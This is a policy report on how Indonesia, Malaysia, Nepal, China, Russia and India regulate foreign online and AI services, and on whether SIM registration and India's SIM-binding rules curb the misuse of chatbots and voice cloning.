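Indonesia requires online services to register, which is less demanding than requiring a licence. Under the 2020 regulation that the ministry later used against Grok, every private online service that Indonesians use, foreign or domestic, must register before it starts operating. A company does this by submitting details about itself and its service through a government portal.

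The ministry, then called Kominfo, first enforced this on a large scale in July 2022. Google, Meta, Twitter and most other big platforms registered around the deadline. Google and hundreds of other companies that had trouble with the system filed by hand on 20 July, and the ministry gave them a month to complete their documents, according to ANTARA's *Kewajiban pendaftaran PSE Google FB Twitter diberi waktu sebulan*. On 30 July internet providers blocked platforms that had not registered, including PayPal, Yahoo and the game shops Steam and Epic Games. Freelancers couldn't reach the money in their PayPal accounts, so the ministry reopened PayPal for a few days to let them withdraw it. Most of the blocked companies registered, and the ministry restored access to them within days.

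That round showed that the threat was real and that enforcement could hurt Indonesians faster than it hurt the company. Later rounds have been more gradual. The ministry writes to a batch of companies, sets a deadline, extends it, and writes again to those that still haven't registered. VOI's *Komdigi Returns To Commemorating 7 PSEs That Have Not Fulfilled Registration Obligations* reports that the ministry wrote to 36 services in 2025, and that seven had still done nothing after the first letter.

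VOI's *Komdigi Sends Letter to 25 Unregistered PSEs in Indonesia* lists all 25 providers that the ministry warned in November 2025. They include OpenAI, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Duolingo, three international hotel groups, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and an Indonesian site for Nivea skin cream. The ministry did not single out AI, and asked the same of ChatGPT as of a hotel booking app.

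A director general at the ministry had already said in February 2023 that ChatGPT would have to register if it was a paid service, according to Tempo's *Indonesian Kominfo Talks of ChatGPT and PSE Regulations* (2023). OpenAI launched its $20 subscription that month. Indonesians then used ChatGPT for nearly three years before the formal warning.

On 26 January 2026 the minister, Meutya Hafid, told a parliamentary committee that the ministry had sent 61 warning letters and that most of the recipients, including OpenAI, had since registered. She also confirmed that Grok was still blocked. Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026) puts the total on the register at 3,805 in December 2025.

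The two cases suggest that registration alone gives a regulator limited control over a provider. X registered in 2022, as Twitter, but Grok's account on X still produced sexual deepfakes of Indonesians, and the ministry had to use a block to get a written promise. Registration probably made it easier to summon the company, but it did not stop the images.

### What a registered company has to do

Registration obliges services to take down content that officials consider illegal, including anything "causing public unrest and disturbing public order". Through a system called SAMAN, the ministry can demand that social platforms remove content within 4 to 24 hours. Global Voices' *Indonesia and the politics of platform governance* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 500 million rupiah (about $29,000) per item, with blocking as the next step. In June 2025 several X accounts that had criticised the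 government received notices that their posts broke the law. Masgustian, a researcher at Gadjah Mada University's Center for Digital Society, told Global Voices that even government agencies disagree about what "harmful content" means.

These powers don't fit a chatbot very well. A takedown order applies to a post that many people can see, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so there is no item to remove, and the user has already read the answer by the time an official complains. The ministry would have to demand a filter instead, for instance on the rapes during the May 1998 riots, a subject Global Voices gives as an example of the uncertainty. A company could install the filter without telling anybody, whereas the author of a deleted post at least knows that it is gone.

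Demands for data fit chatbots better. In October 2025 Indonesia briefly suspended TikTok's local registration because the company had refused to share information about that summer's violent protests, according to AFP's *Under blackout threat, Wikimedia reaches compromise with Indonesia*. TikTok then supplied data on livestream traffic and earnings, the ministry said, and got its registration back within days. This is the clearest case of registration having an effect by itself, since the app kept working and the ministry never interfered with the network. Critics fear this use of registration. Alia Yofira, a researcher at the rights group Purplecode, told Global Voices that the ministry had asked platforms for data on users who earned money from livestreaming the protests, when demonstrators were using the streams to share escape routes and record police violence. The police would learn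 much more about a person from a chatbot's logs than from livestream earnings.

The Wikimedia Foundation had similar objections and did not register. It received its notice in November 2025 and then two extensions, the second until 20 January 2026. On 25 February the ministry blocked the login page for Wikimedia's sites. VOI's *Kemkomdigi Restricts Wikimedia Features because the Foundation Has Not Registered PSE* (2026) explains that anyone could still read Wikipedia but nobody in Indonesia could sign in to edit it. The block was unusually precise, which was possible only because Wikimedia handles logins at a separate address. A ministry could do the same to a chatbot whose accounts run through their own domain, which would affect subscribers most and might not affect anonymous use.

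The ministry then threatened to block everything within seven days, and the two sides talked. According to AFP, the foundation said it had received assurances that there would be no unlawful takedown orders or demands for data that put its volunteer model at risk. It also said the ministry had described the requirement as administrative. Five months earlier, the ministry's Alexander Sabar had said registration was "not merely administrative". The Jakarta Post's *Wikimedia completes Indonesia registration under threat of ban* (2026) reports that the foundation finished registering on 30 April. On 5 May the ministry said it was restoring access, and RRI reports that Sabar confirmed the registration.

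The regulation did not change. A company with a sympathetic cause and a famous product got a private understanding about how the ministry would apply it, but a later minister could disregard that understanding. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI asked for anything similar.

The ministry found that more than 76% of some 10,000 gambling sites it had blocked used Cloudflare's services, and it threatened to cut the company off. But it promised "proportional" enforcement because so many public and commercial services in Indonesia depended on Cloudflare, according to Tasyarani (2025), in *Cloudflare services may be blocked, govt warns*. An AI company could gain similar protection once enough Indonesian banks and shops have built its models into their own apps, because blocking it would disrupt those businesses too.

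An AI company can be under one set of local rules and not another, so its place on the communications ministry's register doesn't show whether it pays tax. The Directorate General of Taxes' *Pajak Digital Capai RP44,55 Triliun, OpenAI Ditunjuk Sebagai Pemungut PPN PMSE* (2025) named OpenAI as a company that must collect value-added tax from Indonesian customers. In April 2026 the tax office removed OpenAI from that list and added Perplexity, an AI search company. VietnamPlus' *Indonesia removes OpenAI from VAT collection list for digital services* (2026) reports that the office called this an administrative adjustment and gave no reason.

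The ministry has continued to send letters. CNN Indonesia's *Strava dan 24 PSE Belum Registrasi, Terancam Diblokir Komdigi* (2026) reports a batch in July that included the exercise app Strava. *25 PSE Privat Terancam Diblokir jika Tak Daftar ke Komdigi, Apa Saja?* (Almira, 2026) describes another 25 companies with a deadline of 22 September. Seven companies had still not registered on 28 September, when the ministry gave them until 1 October, according to CNN Indonesia's *7 PSE Tak Kunjung Daftar, Komdigi Beri Tenggat Waktu Hingga 1 Oktober* (2026). Six years after the rule came in, the ministry is still finding well-known companies that have never registered. It evidently doesn't check before a service opens, although the regulation requires companies to register first.

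### Malaysia's licence and Nepal's ban

Malaysia went further than Indonesia and required a licence, but only from the biggest platforms. From 1 January 2025, any messaging or social media service with at least 8 million users in the country needed a class licence under the Communications and Multimedia Act. TikTok and WeChat applied in time, and Telegram followed. Google argued that YouTube wasn't the kind of service the rule covered, and X said it had fewer than 8 million Malaysian users.

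The government responded by treating the large platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube, as licensed from 1 January 2026, whether or not they applied. This settles whether a company must apply, but the regulator still has no one to fine if a company has no staff or money in Malaysia. The platforms on this list do have staff or money there.

The licence would have been little use against Grok. If X's user figure was right, X fell below the threshold, and Grok's separate app was neither a messaging service nor a social network. The regulator blocked Grok under general provisions of the same Act ten days after the new system began. ChatGPT also falls outside both categories, however many Malaysians use it. The government could add chatbots as a third category, but would then have to decide how to count the users of an assistant inside WhatsApp.

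A 2023 directive in Nepal required social platforms to register and name a local contact, and in late August 2025 the government gave them seven days to comply. Most of the big American companies did not. On 4 September the telecoms authority told internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube and X.

Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption and the wealth that politicians' children showed off online. On 8 September they marched in Kathmandu, and police shot into the crowds and killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night. The prime minister, K.P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day while protesters burned the parliament building. More than 70 people died in all. The ban set off the protests, but it probably would not have brought down a popular government.

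TikTok was one of the few large services still working during those days, because it had registered. Nepal had blocked it from November 2023 to August 2024 and restored it once the company agreed to cooperate. That long block led TikTok to register, whereas the later block of 26 apps lasted four days and led to no registrations. Protesters used TikTok to organise, so its registration did little to help the ministers who had demanded it.

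The list of 26 contained no chatbots. The block on WhatsApp and Messenger cut families off from relatives working abroad, whose earnings the country depends on. Losing ChatGPT would annoy students and office workers but wouldn't separate families, so a government could probably block an unregistered chatbot with less risk of unrest. That risk rises as companies build assistants into messaging apps and search engines.

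### China's permits

China requires a company to have permission before it offers a public chatbot, and several authorities have to give it. A company needs roughly the following:

1. A business in China and, for a commercial service, a value-added telecoms permit from the industry ministry or its provincial office. Foreign investors can generally own no more than half of such a business, although pilot zones have relaxed the limit for some services since 2024.
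2. A filing of its website or app with the same ministry, which in practice means running it from servers in mainland China.
3. An algorithm filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion.
4. A safety assessment and a separate filing for the generative AI service itself.

The fourth step shapes the product itself. A technical standard from February 2024 calls for companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. Malaysia and Indonesia lacked this kind of repeatable test when they asked for "effective safeguards" on Grok. It works as well for politics as for deepfakes, and the standard's first category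 of risk is content that violates "core socialist values". By the end of March 2025 the regulator had accepted 346 services.

The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to companies that use a model only internally. They do not ban foreign services by name. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese law, Article 20 instructs the regulator to notify "relevant institutions", which then take technical measures against it, in effect a network block. Article 23 requires providers to hold any other permits the law demands, and foreign investment to follow the investment rules. Those two provisions link the AI rules to the telecoms rules.

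Two weeks before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred apps that offered ChatGPT or similar services from its Chinese app store, and told developers that such apps needed a permit from the industry ministry. Many of the apps were small intermediaries that a network block on OpenAI would have missed. Apple didn't need the telecoms permit itself, but it has shops, factories and millions of customers in China, so it made the permit a condition of listing such apps.

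China's permits clearly bring AI under local rules, but they mostly apply to Chinese companies. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and Berger and Shavitt found it blocked there in any case, so whether a foreign provider would submit to the permits is untested. China could also do without foreign chatbots because it had Baidu, Alibaba and later DeepSeek. Indonesia and Malaysia have no such substitutes, so copying China's list of permits would mostly leave them with fewer services.

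### Russia's dropped ban

Russia came close to writing a ban on foreign AI into law in 2026 but left it out. On 20 March, Osborn reported for Reuters that the digital development ministry had proposed letting the government prohibit or restrict "cross-border" AI technologies. A lawyer quoted by the state news agency RIA took this to mean any foreign model that sends users' questions to a developer abroad, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. An AI service with more than 500,000 Russian users a day would also have had to store their data in Russia for three years.

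On 8 July the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, adopted a very different text, which the president signed on 26 July. According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it no longer contained the ban on cross-border AI, the concept of "trusted" models, or the rules on liability and on copyright in AI output. The remaining provisions mainly support Russian developers. The law creates two privileged kinds of model. A Russian company must control a "sovereign" model completely, while a "national" model may use foreign open-source components. Both must keep data in Russian data centres and conform to Russian law and "traditional" values.

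Commentators have suggested two explanations for the change, but neither fully accounts for it. The law firm Denuo attributes it to the presidential council on civil legislation, which found that parts of the original contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. That would explain why the drafters dropped the copyright and liability rules, but the criticisms Denuo reports have no obvious connection with a ban on ChatGPT.

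The other explanation is that Russia depends on foreign models. This explains why the law has a "national" category that allows foreign open-source parts, but the March draft was never a threat to Russian products built on those models. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) cites tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled newspaper, which concluded that every major Russian assistant except Sberbank's GigaChat was built on Qwen, an open model from China's Alibaba. Yandex says in its documentation that it started training from Qwen's weights. RIA's lawyer thought that Russian organisations could safely run Qwen or DeepSeek on their own machines, since no data would leave.

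A third possibility is that the government didn't need the ban. It can already require foreign services to keep Russians' data in Russia, and used that rule to block LinkedIn in 2016. It has also blocked YouTube, WhatsApp and Telegram without any law about AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially serve the country. If so, a ban would have annoyed the many Russian companies that use foreign models through intermediaries, without giving the authorities any new power. This is conjecture, but it fits the rest of the law, which leaves the government free to act later.

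The most important part of that freedom is the power to decide where only sovereign or national models may be used. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example of these "sensitive" areas. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), the government has yet to list the sectors. A model already in use in one of them on 1 March 2027 can stay until 1 September 2032 if its data is processed and stored in Russia, a condition ChatGPT doesn't meet as OpenAI runs it. There are no penalties yet. Russia has therefore dropped a general ban on foreign chatbots but can still exclude them from government offices, and perhaps from banks and hospitals. The software entrepreneur Nataliya Kasperskaya says the law will entrench Sberbank and Yandex.

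### Phone companies that sell AI

Regulators can enforce licence conditions on phone companies even where they can't enforce rules on OpenAI, so they could use those conditions to influence the AI subscriptions that operators bundle with their plans. Telkomsel, Indonesia's largest mobile operator, launched a bundle with ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, at a promotional price from 50,000 rupiah (about $3) until 30 April 2026 and a regular price of 75,000 rupiah a month after that. Marketing-Interactive's *Telkomsel, OpenAI launch SEA's first ChatGPT Go bundled plan in Indonesia* describes a package of up to two months' access and 3 gigabytes of data for the ChatGPT app only. Customers could buy it in Telkomsel's app, or get ChatGPT Go with some home broadband plans. In India, Airtel offered its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity's paid service in July 2025, and three months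 later Jio began giving customers on its 5G tariffs 18 months of Google's paid Gemini plan.

A regulator could tell these operators to sell only AI services that are on the national register. It could also bar them from bundling a chatbot with a child's SIM card. Operators are well placed to apply that rule because they have already checked the customer's identity, which the AI company usually hasn't. The regulator could also order them to suspend a bundle during a dispute, which would put some pressure on the AI company without cutting off existing users.

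Existing rules on tariffs already affect the bundles. Since 2016 India has forbidden operators to charge different prices for data depending on what customers use it for, which ended Facebook's free package of selected websites there. Telkomsel's offer of 3 gigabytes of data usable only for ChatGPT would probably break this rule in India. Airtel and Jio comply because they give away the AI subscription and charge for data as usual. India's telecoms regulator has therefore influenced how people get AI, though it has no authority over AI companies.

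Suspending a bundle puts limited pressure on the AI company, because anyone can still go to the chatbot's website. In November 2025 OpenAI gave Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go without going through an operator. The company would lose some new customers, which might persuade it to make a small change, such as adding an age check, but probably not to retrain a model. No regulator appears to have tried this. Governments may also be reluctant, since the state often owns part of the operator selling the bundle. Telkomsel, for example, belongs mostly to Telkom Indonesia, which the Indonesian state controls.

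### Records worth checking

The best test would be a registered AI company refusing to obey an order. Indonesia and OpenAI have had no such public dispute, so it is unclear whether the ministry would block a service as popular as ChatGPT.

Company transparency reports offer less dramatic evidence that is easier to get. OpenAI publishes how many government requests for user data it receives, which would show whether Indonesia's requests, and the share OpenAI granted, rose after the company registered. Wikimedia's reports also cover demands to remove content, which would show whether the ministry kept its assurances.

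Detecting quiet filtering would take an experiment. Every week, researchers could put the same few hundred questions to a chatbot from Indonesian and Philippine accounts, in Indonesian and English, including questions about the 1998 riots and recent protests. OpenAI has already registered, so it is too late to run a before-and-after test on its chatbot, but Indonesia sends out a new batch of letters every few months. If the researchers started before the next AI company received one, they could see whether its answers to the Indonesian accounts moved away from its answers to the Philippine accounts after it registered.

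## Do registered SIM cards curb the misuse of AI?

SIM registration could help a government identify the person using an AI service, not just the company providing it, but only if the AI account requires a phone number and that number can be traced to the right person. Often neither is true. ChatGPT works without a phone number, and a fraudster who does need one can buy a verification code sent to a stranger's SIM card for a few cents.

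More than 150 governments require SIM registration, but there is little evidence that it has reduced crime anywhere. India is trying a stricter rule, SIM binding, which would stop a messaging app from working when the user removes its SIM card from the phone. That could hinder fraudsters who contact victims through WhatsApp, including those who use cloned voices, but it would do much less about the AI services that make the voices.

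### From an identity card to an AI account

In a country with SIM registration, the police could in principle identify someone who misused an AI service because of four steps:

1. A customer shows an identity document to a phone shop, and the operator links the name to the SIM card.
2. The customer opens an account with an AI company and enters the phone number. The company texts a one-time code to it, and the customer types in the code.
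3. The company stores the number with the account.
4. After a crime, the police ask the AI company for the number and the operator for the name.

The last step works only if the police know which account to ask about. A cloned voice on a phone call seldom carries any trace of the account that made it. The Grok scandal of January 2026 was unusual because people requested the images in public replies from their own X accounts. Usually the AI company has to find the culprit in its logs, or the police have to find the suspect some other way, in which case they hardly need the SIM register.

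The name on the SIM card may also be wrong. heise's *India forces WhatsApp and Telegram into permanent SIM binding* cites an expert interviewed by the Indian outlet MediaNama, who said that fraudsters get SIM cards with fake or borrowed IDs and need only ten cards for a hundred victims. India already checks customers' identities, yet its telecoms department says its face-recognition software has found millions of connections obtained with forged documents. China has some of the strictest SIM rules in the world, including a face scan for new customers since December 2019, but its police still launched a national campaign in 2020 against people who sell their SIM and bank cards to fraudsters.

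Someone without a SIM card can use a shared number from a website that publishes the texts it receives, including one-time codes. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that nearly 80% of the messages in its dataset from such sites contained a one-time code. Messages for creating fake accounts had grown from thousands a year in 2018 to millions. The numbers may belong to any country, so a strict register in one country doesn't help if the AI company accepts numbers from another.

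Many AI services require only an email address to sign up. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, assessed six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four asked for no more than a name or an email address. Voice cloning is one of the AI tools most useful to phone fraudsters, so sign-up requirements matter more for these products than for the big chatbots.

Businesses can reach the same models through a programming interface (API) or rent them from a cloud company. The AI company then knows the business but not the business's customers. Criminals also steal access. In early 2025 Microsoft took legal action against a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI service and sold the access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities. A phone check on those accounts would have led to the customers whose credentials the group had stolen. An open-weight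 model on the user's own computer needs no account.

### Which AI services ask for a phone number

The big chatbot companies differ a good deal, and none of them relies on the phone number alone to identify people it considers risky.

| Service | What the user needs | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT without an account | Nothing | Mostly unavailable in Europe |
| ChatGPT account | No phone number | In some countries, including India, new users can sign up with only a phone number |
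| OpenAI's API | A phone number for the first access key | Each number works up to three times |
| Claude | A phone number that can receive texts | Three accounts per number, supported countries only, no internet phone numbers |
| Gemini | Nothing for some features, a Google account for the rest | |

OpenAI used to require a phone number from new ChatGPT users but no longer does, according to its *What does phone verification look like?* page. People can use ChatGPT without an account, though OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* explains that this option is not available to most Europeans. Google's *Use Gemini Apps* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini. Anthropic, by contrast, asks every new Claude user for a number to prevent "spam and abuse", according to its *Verify your phone number*. It refuses the cheap internet numbers that fake-account sellers often use.

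OpenAI sometimes sends its API verification code through WhatsApp, and its help page gives India as an example. A WhatsApp account can currently keep working after its SIM card stops working, so its holder could probably pass OpenAI's check without having the card. If India manages to bind WhatsApp accounts to their SIM cards, it would close this gap without making any rule about AI.

For riskier uses, the companies check identity documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks some users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, which an outside firm collects and stores. OpenAI introduced a similar check for organisations that want certain advanced models through its API, and one ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days (Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*). Criminals can also get round these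 checks with stolen documents, but they are still stronger evidence of identity than a phone number, which shows only that a shop may once have seen a document.

### The record of SIM registration

Mexico has tried SIM registration three times. In 2009 it set up a register to combat extortion and kidnapping by phone. Customers sent in their details by text message, operators barely checked them, and some people reportedly registered as President Felipe Calderón. Copies of the data were soon reportedly on sale. The Senate found that extortion calls had risen by 40% and kidnappings by 8% between 2009 and 2010, and Congress abolished the register about three years after it began. Those figures don't show that registration made crime worse, because Mexico's drug war was escalating at the time. But the senators also said the register wrongly assumed that criminals would use phones in their own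 names.

Mexico's second attempt at SIM registration, in 2021, would have collected biometric data, but the Supreme Court struck it down a year later, before it started. The third began on 9 January 2026. Operators now have to link each line to the owner's national population number, and the rules gave existing customers until the end of June to register. Almost immediately, a flaw in the registration site of Telcel, the largest operator, exposed customers' personal details to people who entered those customers' phone numbers. Telcel fixed the flaw. The new rules are more likely to produce accurate names than the 2009 system of registering by text message, but it is too early to judge their effect on crime.

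A regulator can make operators take registration seriously, as Nigeria's did. In September 2015 kidnappers seized Olu Falae, a former finance minister, and used MTN numbers to demand a ransom. The next month the Nigerian Communications Commission fined MTN 1.04 trillion naira, then about $5.2 billion, or 200,000 naira for each of the 5.2 million unregistered SIM cards it had left active. MTN eventually settled for 330 billion naira. The government later ordered customers to link their SIM cards to their national identity numbers, and in April 2022 it blocked outgoing calls from about 73 million unlinked lines.

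Kidnapping continued despite a fine large enough to threaten the company. Nigeria's statistics office estimated from a household survey that families paid about 2.2 trillion naira in ransoms between May 2023 and April 2024. Better registration may have helped the police in some cases, but kidnappers kept using phones.

The Philippines passed its SIM registration law in October 2022, mainly to stop scam texts. By the deadline in July 2023, customers had registered about 114 million of 168 million SIM cards. Investigators then told senators that they had registered cards using an ID with a photo of a monkey. Police raids on scam centres turned up thousands of registered SIM cards. Some fraudsters switched to messaging apps, and others drove around with fake base stations, which send texts straight to nearby phones and need no registered SIM card.

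The GSMA, which represents mobile operators, reviewed mandatory SIM registration in 2013 and again in 2016 and found no empirical evidence that it reduced crime. Its members pay for registration, so it has a reason to be sceptical, but governments had good reason to publish contrary evidence and did not. The European Commission asked member states for evidence in 2012 and saw no need for a common EU rule. Kevin Donovan and Aaron Martin, academics who studied registration across Africa, warned in 2014 that it could exclude poor users and extend surveillance, while its benefits remained unproven.

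None of these reviews is a controlled test. Governments often introduce registration when crime is rising, so a before-and-after comparison makes registration look less effective than it is. SIM records may also help police solve cases without lowering the overall crime rate.

South Korea is more relevant to AI, because phone contracts there have long required identification. Its police recorded about 1,200 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2024, up from 180 in 2023, and four in five of the 682 suspects they caught were teenagers. Registration evidently didn't deter the teenagers, many of whom probably had phones in a parent's name. The police could still catch these suspects, which suggests that identification could help against careless users if the police know where to look.

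### What a phone-verified account costs

Researchers at the University of Cambridge run the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which collects daily prices of verification codes for more than 500 online platforms. Its *Methodology* lists OpenAI among them. A seller receives the code on its own SIM card or virtual number and passes it to the buyer, who gets an account verified with someone else's number.

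Over the year to July 2025, an SMS verification code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Russia also requires identification for SIM cards but has the lowest price of the five, so an ID requirement alone evidently isn't enough to make codes expensive.

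When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one big seller and more than 90% with another, largely because platforms have started rejecting virtual numbers. If the seller gives no refunds, a 26-cent code that works 21% of the time costs about $1.24 per working account.

The sellers can operate on a very large scale. In October 2025 police from Latvia, Austria and Estonia, working with Europol, raided a network in Latvia that rented out phone numbers. They arrested seven people and seized 1,200 SIM boxes (devices that hold many SIM cards at once) containing 40,000 active cards, along with hundreds of thousands of other cards. The numbers came from people in more than 80 countries, and customers had used them to create over 49 million accounts. Investigators linked the network to more than 1,700 fraud cases in Austria, with losses of about €4.5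 million, and 1,500 cases in Latvia.

These prices can be used to estimate roughly what registration costs a fraudster. Suppose a gang needs five accounts with an AI company and 100 messaging accounts every month. It needs far more messaging accounts because victims report them and the platforms shut them down, while one AI account is enough to write scripts or clone voices for all of them. British prices represent a country without an ID rule, and Japanese prices represent a country with a strict one.

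| Monthly cost of codes | No ID rule | Strict rule, AI company accepts foreign numbers | Strict rule, AI company accepts only local numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 AI accounts | $0.50 | $0.50 | $24.65 |
| 100 messaging accounts | $10.00 | $493.00 | $493.00 |
| Total | $10.50 | $493.50 | $517.65 |

Strict registration adds at most $483 a month in the middle column, all of it on messaging accounts. The true figure is lower, because SIM cards in Japan would cost more than in Britain even without the ID rule. Requiring the AI company to accept only local numbers adds another $24. The average loss per Austrian case in the Latvian investigation was about €2,600, so the money taken from one victim would cover the combined extra cost for more than five months.

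Registration has more effect on abuse that earns little per account. The Cambridge researchers report that about ten euros buys 200 fake comments, or roughly five cents each. If an account costs $4.83 more to open, the seller has to sell nearly 100 extra comments from it to cover the difference. So registration could reduce bulk spam while barely affecting scammers who persuade pensioners to transfer their savings.

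Japan's experience partly supports this. Codes there are expensive, yet police recorded more than 70 billion yen (about $470 million) in losses to phone fraud and similar scams in 2024, then a record. Callers increasingly used foreign numbers.

Fraudsters can also spread the cost of a SIM card over several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this in *Identity Amortization*. If a number costs *K* and supports *m* accounts, and each account has other costs of *c*, a fraudster who opens all *m* accounts on every number pays *K/m + c* per account. An honest person with one account pays *K + c*.

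Take an invented case in which a SIM card costs $6, registration adds $6 in time or bribes, other costs are $1 per account, and the AI company allows three accounts per number, as Anthropic does:

- An honest user's cost rises from $7 to $13 because of registration.
- A fraudster's cost per account rises from $3 to $5.
- If the company instead allowed one account per number and the government required no registration, the fraudster would pay $7 and the honest user's cost would stay at $7.

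In this example, the company's limit does more to curb misuse than the government's register and doesn't burden most honest users, though it would disadvantage families who share a phone. Maleki and colleagues warn that raising the price of a product that honest people also buy can hurt them more than the attacker. Using published prices for phone verification, they found that estimates based on one number per account overstated an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

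A limit on one platform doesn't stop a seller from using the same SIM card on others. Anton Dek, who led the Cambridge research, says one card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover its cost from popular apps like Telegram and then profit from the rest. Verification codes for AI services are therefore almost a by-product, and registration would raise their price much only if it made the whole business unprofitable.

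### India's SIM-binding directions

On 28 November 2025 India's Department of Telecommunications directed eight services to check continuously, after an account is opened, that the registered SIM card is in the phone and active. The services were WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Snapchat, Arattai, ShareChat, Josh and JioChat. They had 90 days to comply and 120 days to report back, according to *DOT's directions for SIM binding for prevention of misuse of telecommunication identifiers* (2025).

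The directions also required web versions to log users out at least every six hours. Users would then have to relink the computer by scanning a QR code with the phone. The department was concerned that someone could log in once in India and then run the session from abroad for months.

Binding would disrupt the market in codes more than ordinary registration does. A seller today can pass on a code and then use the SIM card for something else. Under binding, the card would have to stay in a phone with the app for as long as the buyer wanted the account. The seller would need to rent out remote control of the phone, which costs much more than forwarding a text. But one phone can hold many apps, so sellers could still spread the cost across customers.

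Because the directions allow roaming, a scam centre in Cambodia could bring in Indian SIM cards and keep them in its phones. But the cards would have to stay active, so the operator could see which foreign network each one was using. That would give the police a rough location even if the name on the card was false, which seems a more realistic benefit than finding the fraudster's name in the register.

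It is technically difficult for messaging apps to check continuously for a SIM card. Verghese and colleagues explain that Android and Apple phones restrict apps from reading a SIM card's identifiers, so the apps must rely on permitted system functions or ask the operator whether a number is valid. On phones with two SIM cards, the apps must also work out which one belongs to the account. Verghese and colleagues know of no comparable country that requires messaging apps to make these continuous checks.

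Mobile operators backed the rule through their association, while the Broadband India Forum, which represents digital platforms, raised "serious concerns" about overreach and asked for a pause (Telangana Today's *India's new SIM-binding rule for WhatsApp and other apps* (2025)). The operators are not neutral, since they had asked the government to license messaging apps a year earlier, according to Inc42's *DoT Mandates SIM Binding For WhatsApp, Telegram*. Companies also question the department's legal authority. The practical objections are serious too, because travellers often swap their Indian SIM card for a local one to avoid roaming charges, and office workers use messaging apps on several devices.

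By early June, after the February deadline had passed, the government had extended it to 31 December 2026 and replaced the six-hour logout with one that depends on signs of fraud, according to Outlook Business' *Dot Extends SIM-Binding Deadline For Messaging Apps To Dec 31* (2026). The platforms had said they would not be technically ready until October or November. In October, government statements still gave conflicting instructions on when browser sessions had to end, according to EconoTimes' *India Sets Dec. 31, 2026, Deadline for Messaging App SIM Rules* (2026).

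WhatsApp, which has more than 500 million users in India, had still not complied by mid-November. It offered to apply the rule only to "high-risk users", which it said made up 3% to 4% of its Indian users, or at least 15 million people. A government panel on cyberfraud rejected the offer on 16 November, saying that the company's risk assessments might miss some threats (Kanchwala, 2026, *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rule, Faces December 31 Deadline From Government*). The ministry is holding WhatsApp to the 31 December deadline.

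The panel has a point, since WhatsApp would be deciding which of its customers to inconvenience. But the offer would have spared about 96% of users, and the government could have tested it for a few months against reported scams. Fraud is a serious problem in India, where people reported 22,151 "digital arrest" scams in 2026 up to early December and lost $2.5 billion to cyberfraud in 2025. Neither figure shows how many fraudsters used accounts without a SIM card, which is the only part of the problem that SIM binding addresses.

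### Could India bind chatbots too?

The department's rules seem to allow it to extend SIM binding to chatbots. If it did, the requirement would cover Claude, which asks every new user for a phone number, and the ChatGPT accounts that Indians open with only a phone number.

A SIM-binding rule that covers only companies that use phone numbers would give them a reason to stop collecting the numbers, leaving the police with less information than before. OpenAI, for example, could ask Indian users for an email address instead. To prevent this, the government would first have to require companies to collect phone numbers, a much bigger demand than the messaging directions made. WhatsApp can't easily drop phone numbers because its users find one another by them. It has been working on usernames, but in July the Indian government asked it to justify the feature and freeze the launch (Geo News' *WhatsApp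 faces major setback in India after latest warning* (2026)).

SIM binding is also hard to apply to AI because people often use it on devices without a SIM card. Many use chatbots in a laptop browser, so the government would need something like the six-hour logout that it has already abandoned for messaging. Software that calls a model through an API runs on a server, where nobody is present to scan a QR code. The AI company could check the developer's SIM card, but the developer may have left the firm that runs the software.

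If a government wants AI companies to identify their users, ID checks like those Anthropic and OpenAI already run on some customers would be more accurate than registered SIM cards. A regulator could require these checks only for voice cloning, edits of photos of real people, or high-volume API use. Such a rule wouldn't need telecoms powers or involve phone operators.

### Exclusion and anonymity

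SIM registration mostly burdens people who have done nothing wrong. According to the World Bank, roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and they are disproportionately poor. When Nigeria barred 73 million lines from making calls, some were spare or abandoned, but others belonged to traders and farmers who needed them for work. If chatbots required a registered SIM card, people without one would also lose AI help with tasks such as writing to a landlord or understanding a prescription.

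Privacy matters more for a chatbot than for an ordinary phone number. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts, sexuality and political opinions, often because they don't want to ask anyone they know. A government that obtained the chat logs could easily use a SIM register to identify the person behind each account. An abused spouse whose husband registered the family's SIM cards could also find the chatbot account in his name.

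*India's tussle with WhatsApp over usernames could set a bad precedent* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports that experts fear other governments will make similar demands if WhatsApp gives in to India's requests. A company that has built SIM binding for its largest market can no longer tell other governments that SIM binding is impossible. Governments in countries with weak courts would gain a way to identify critics, whatever India intended.

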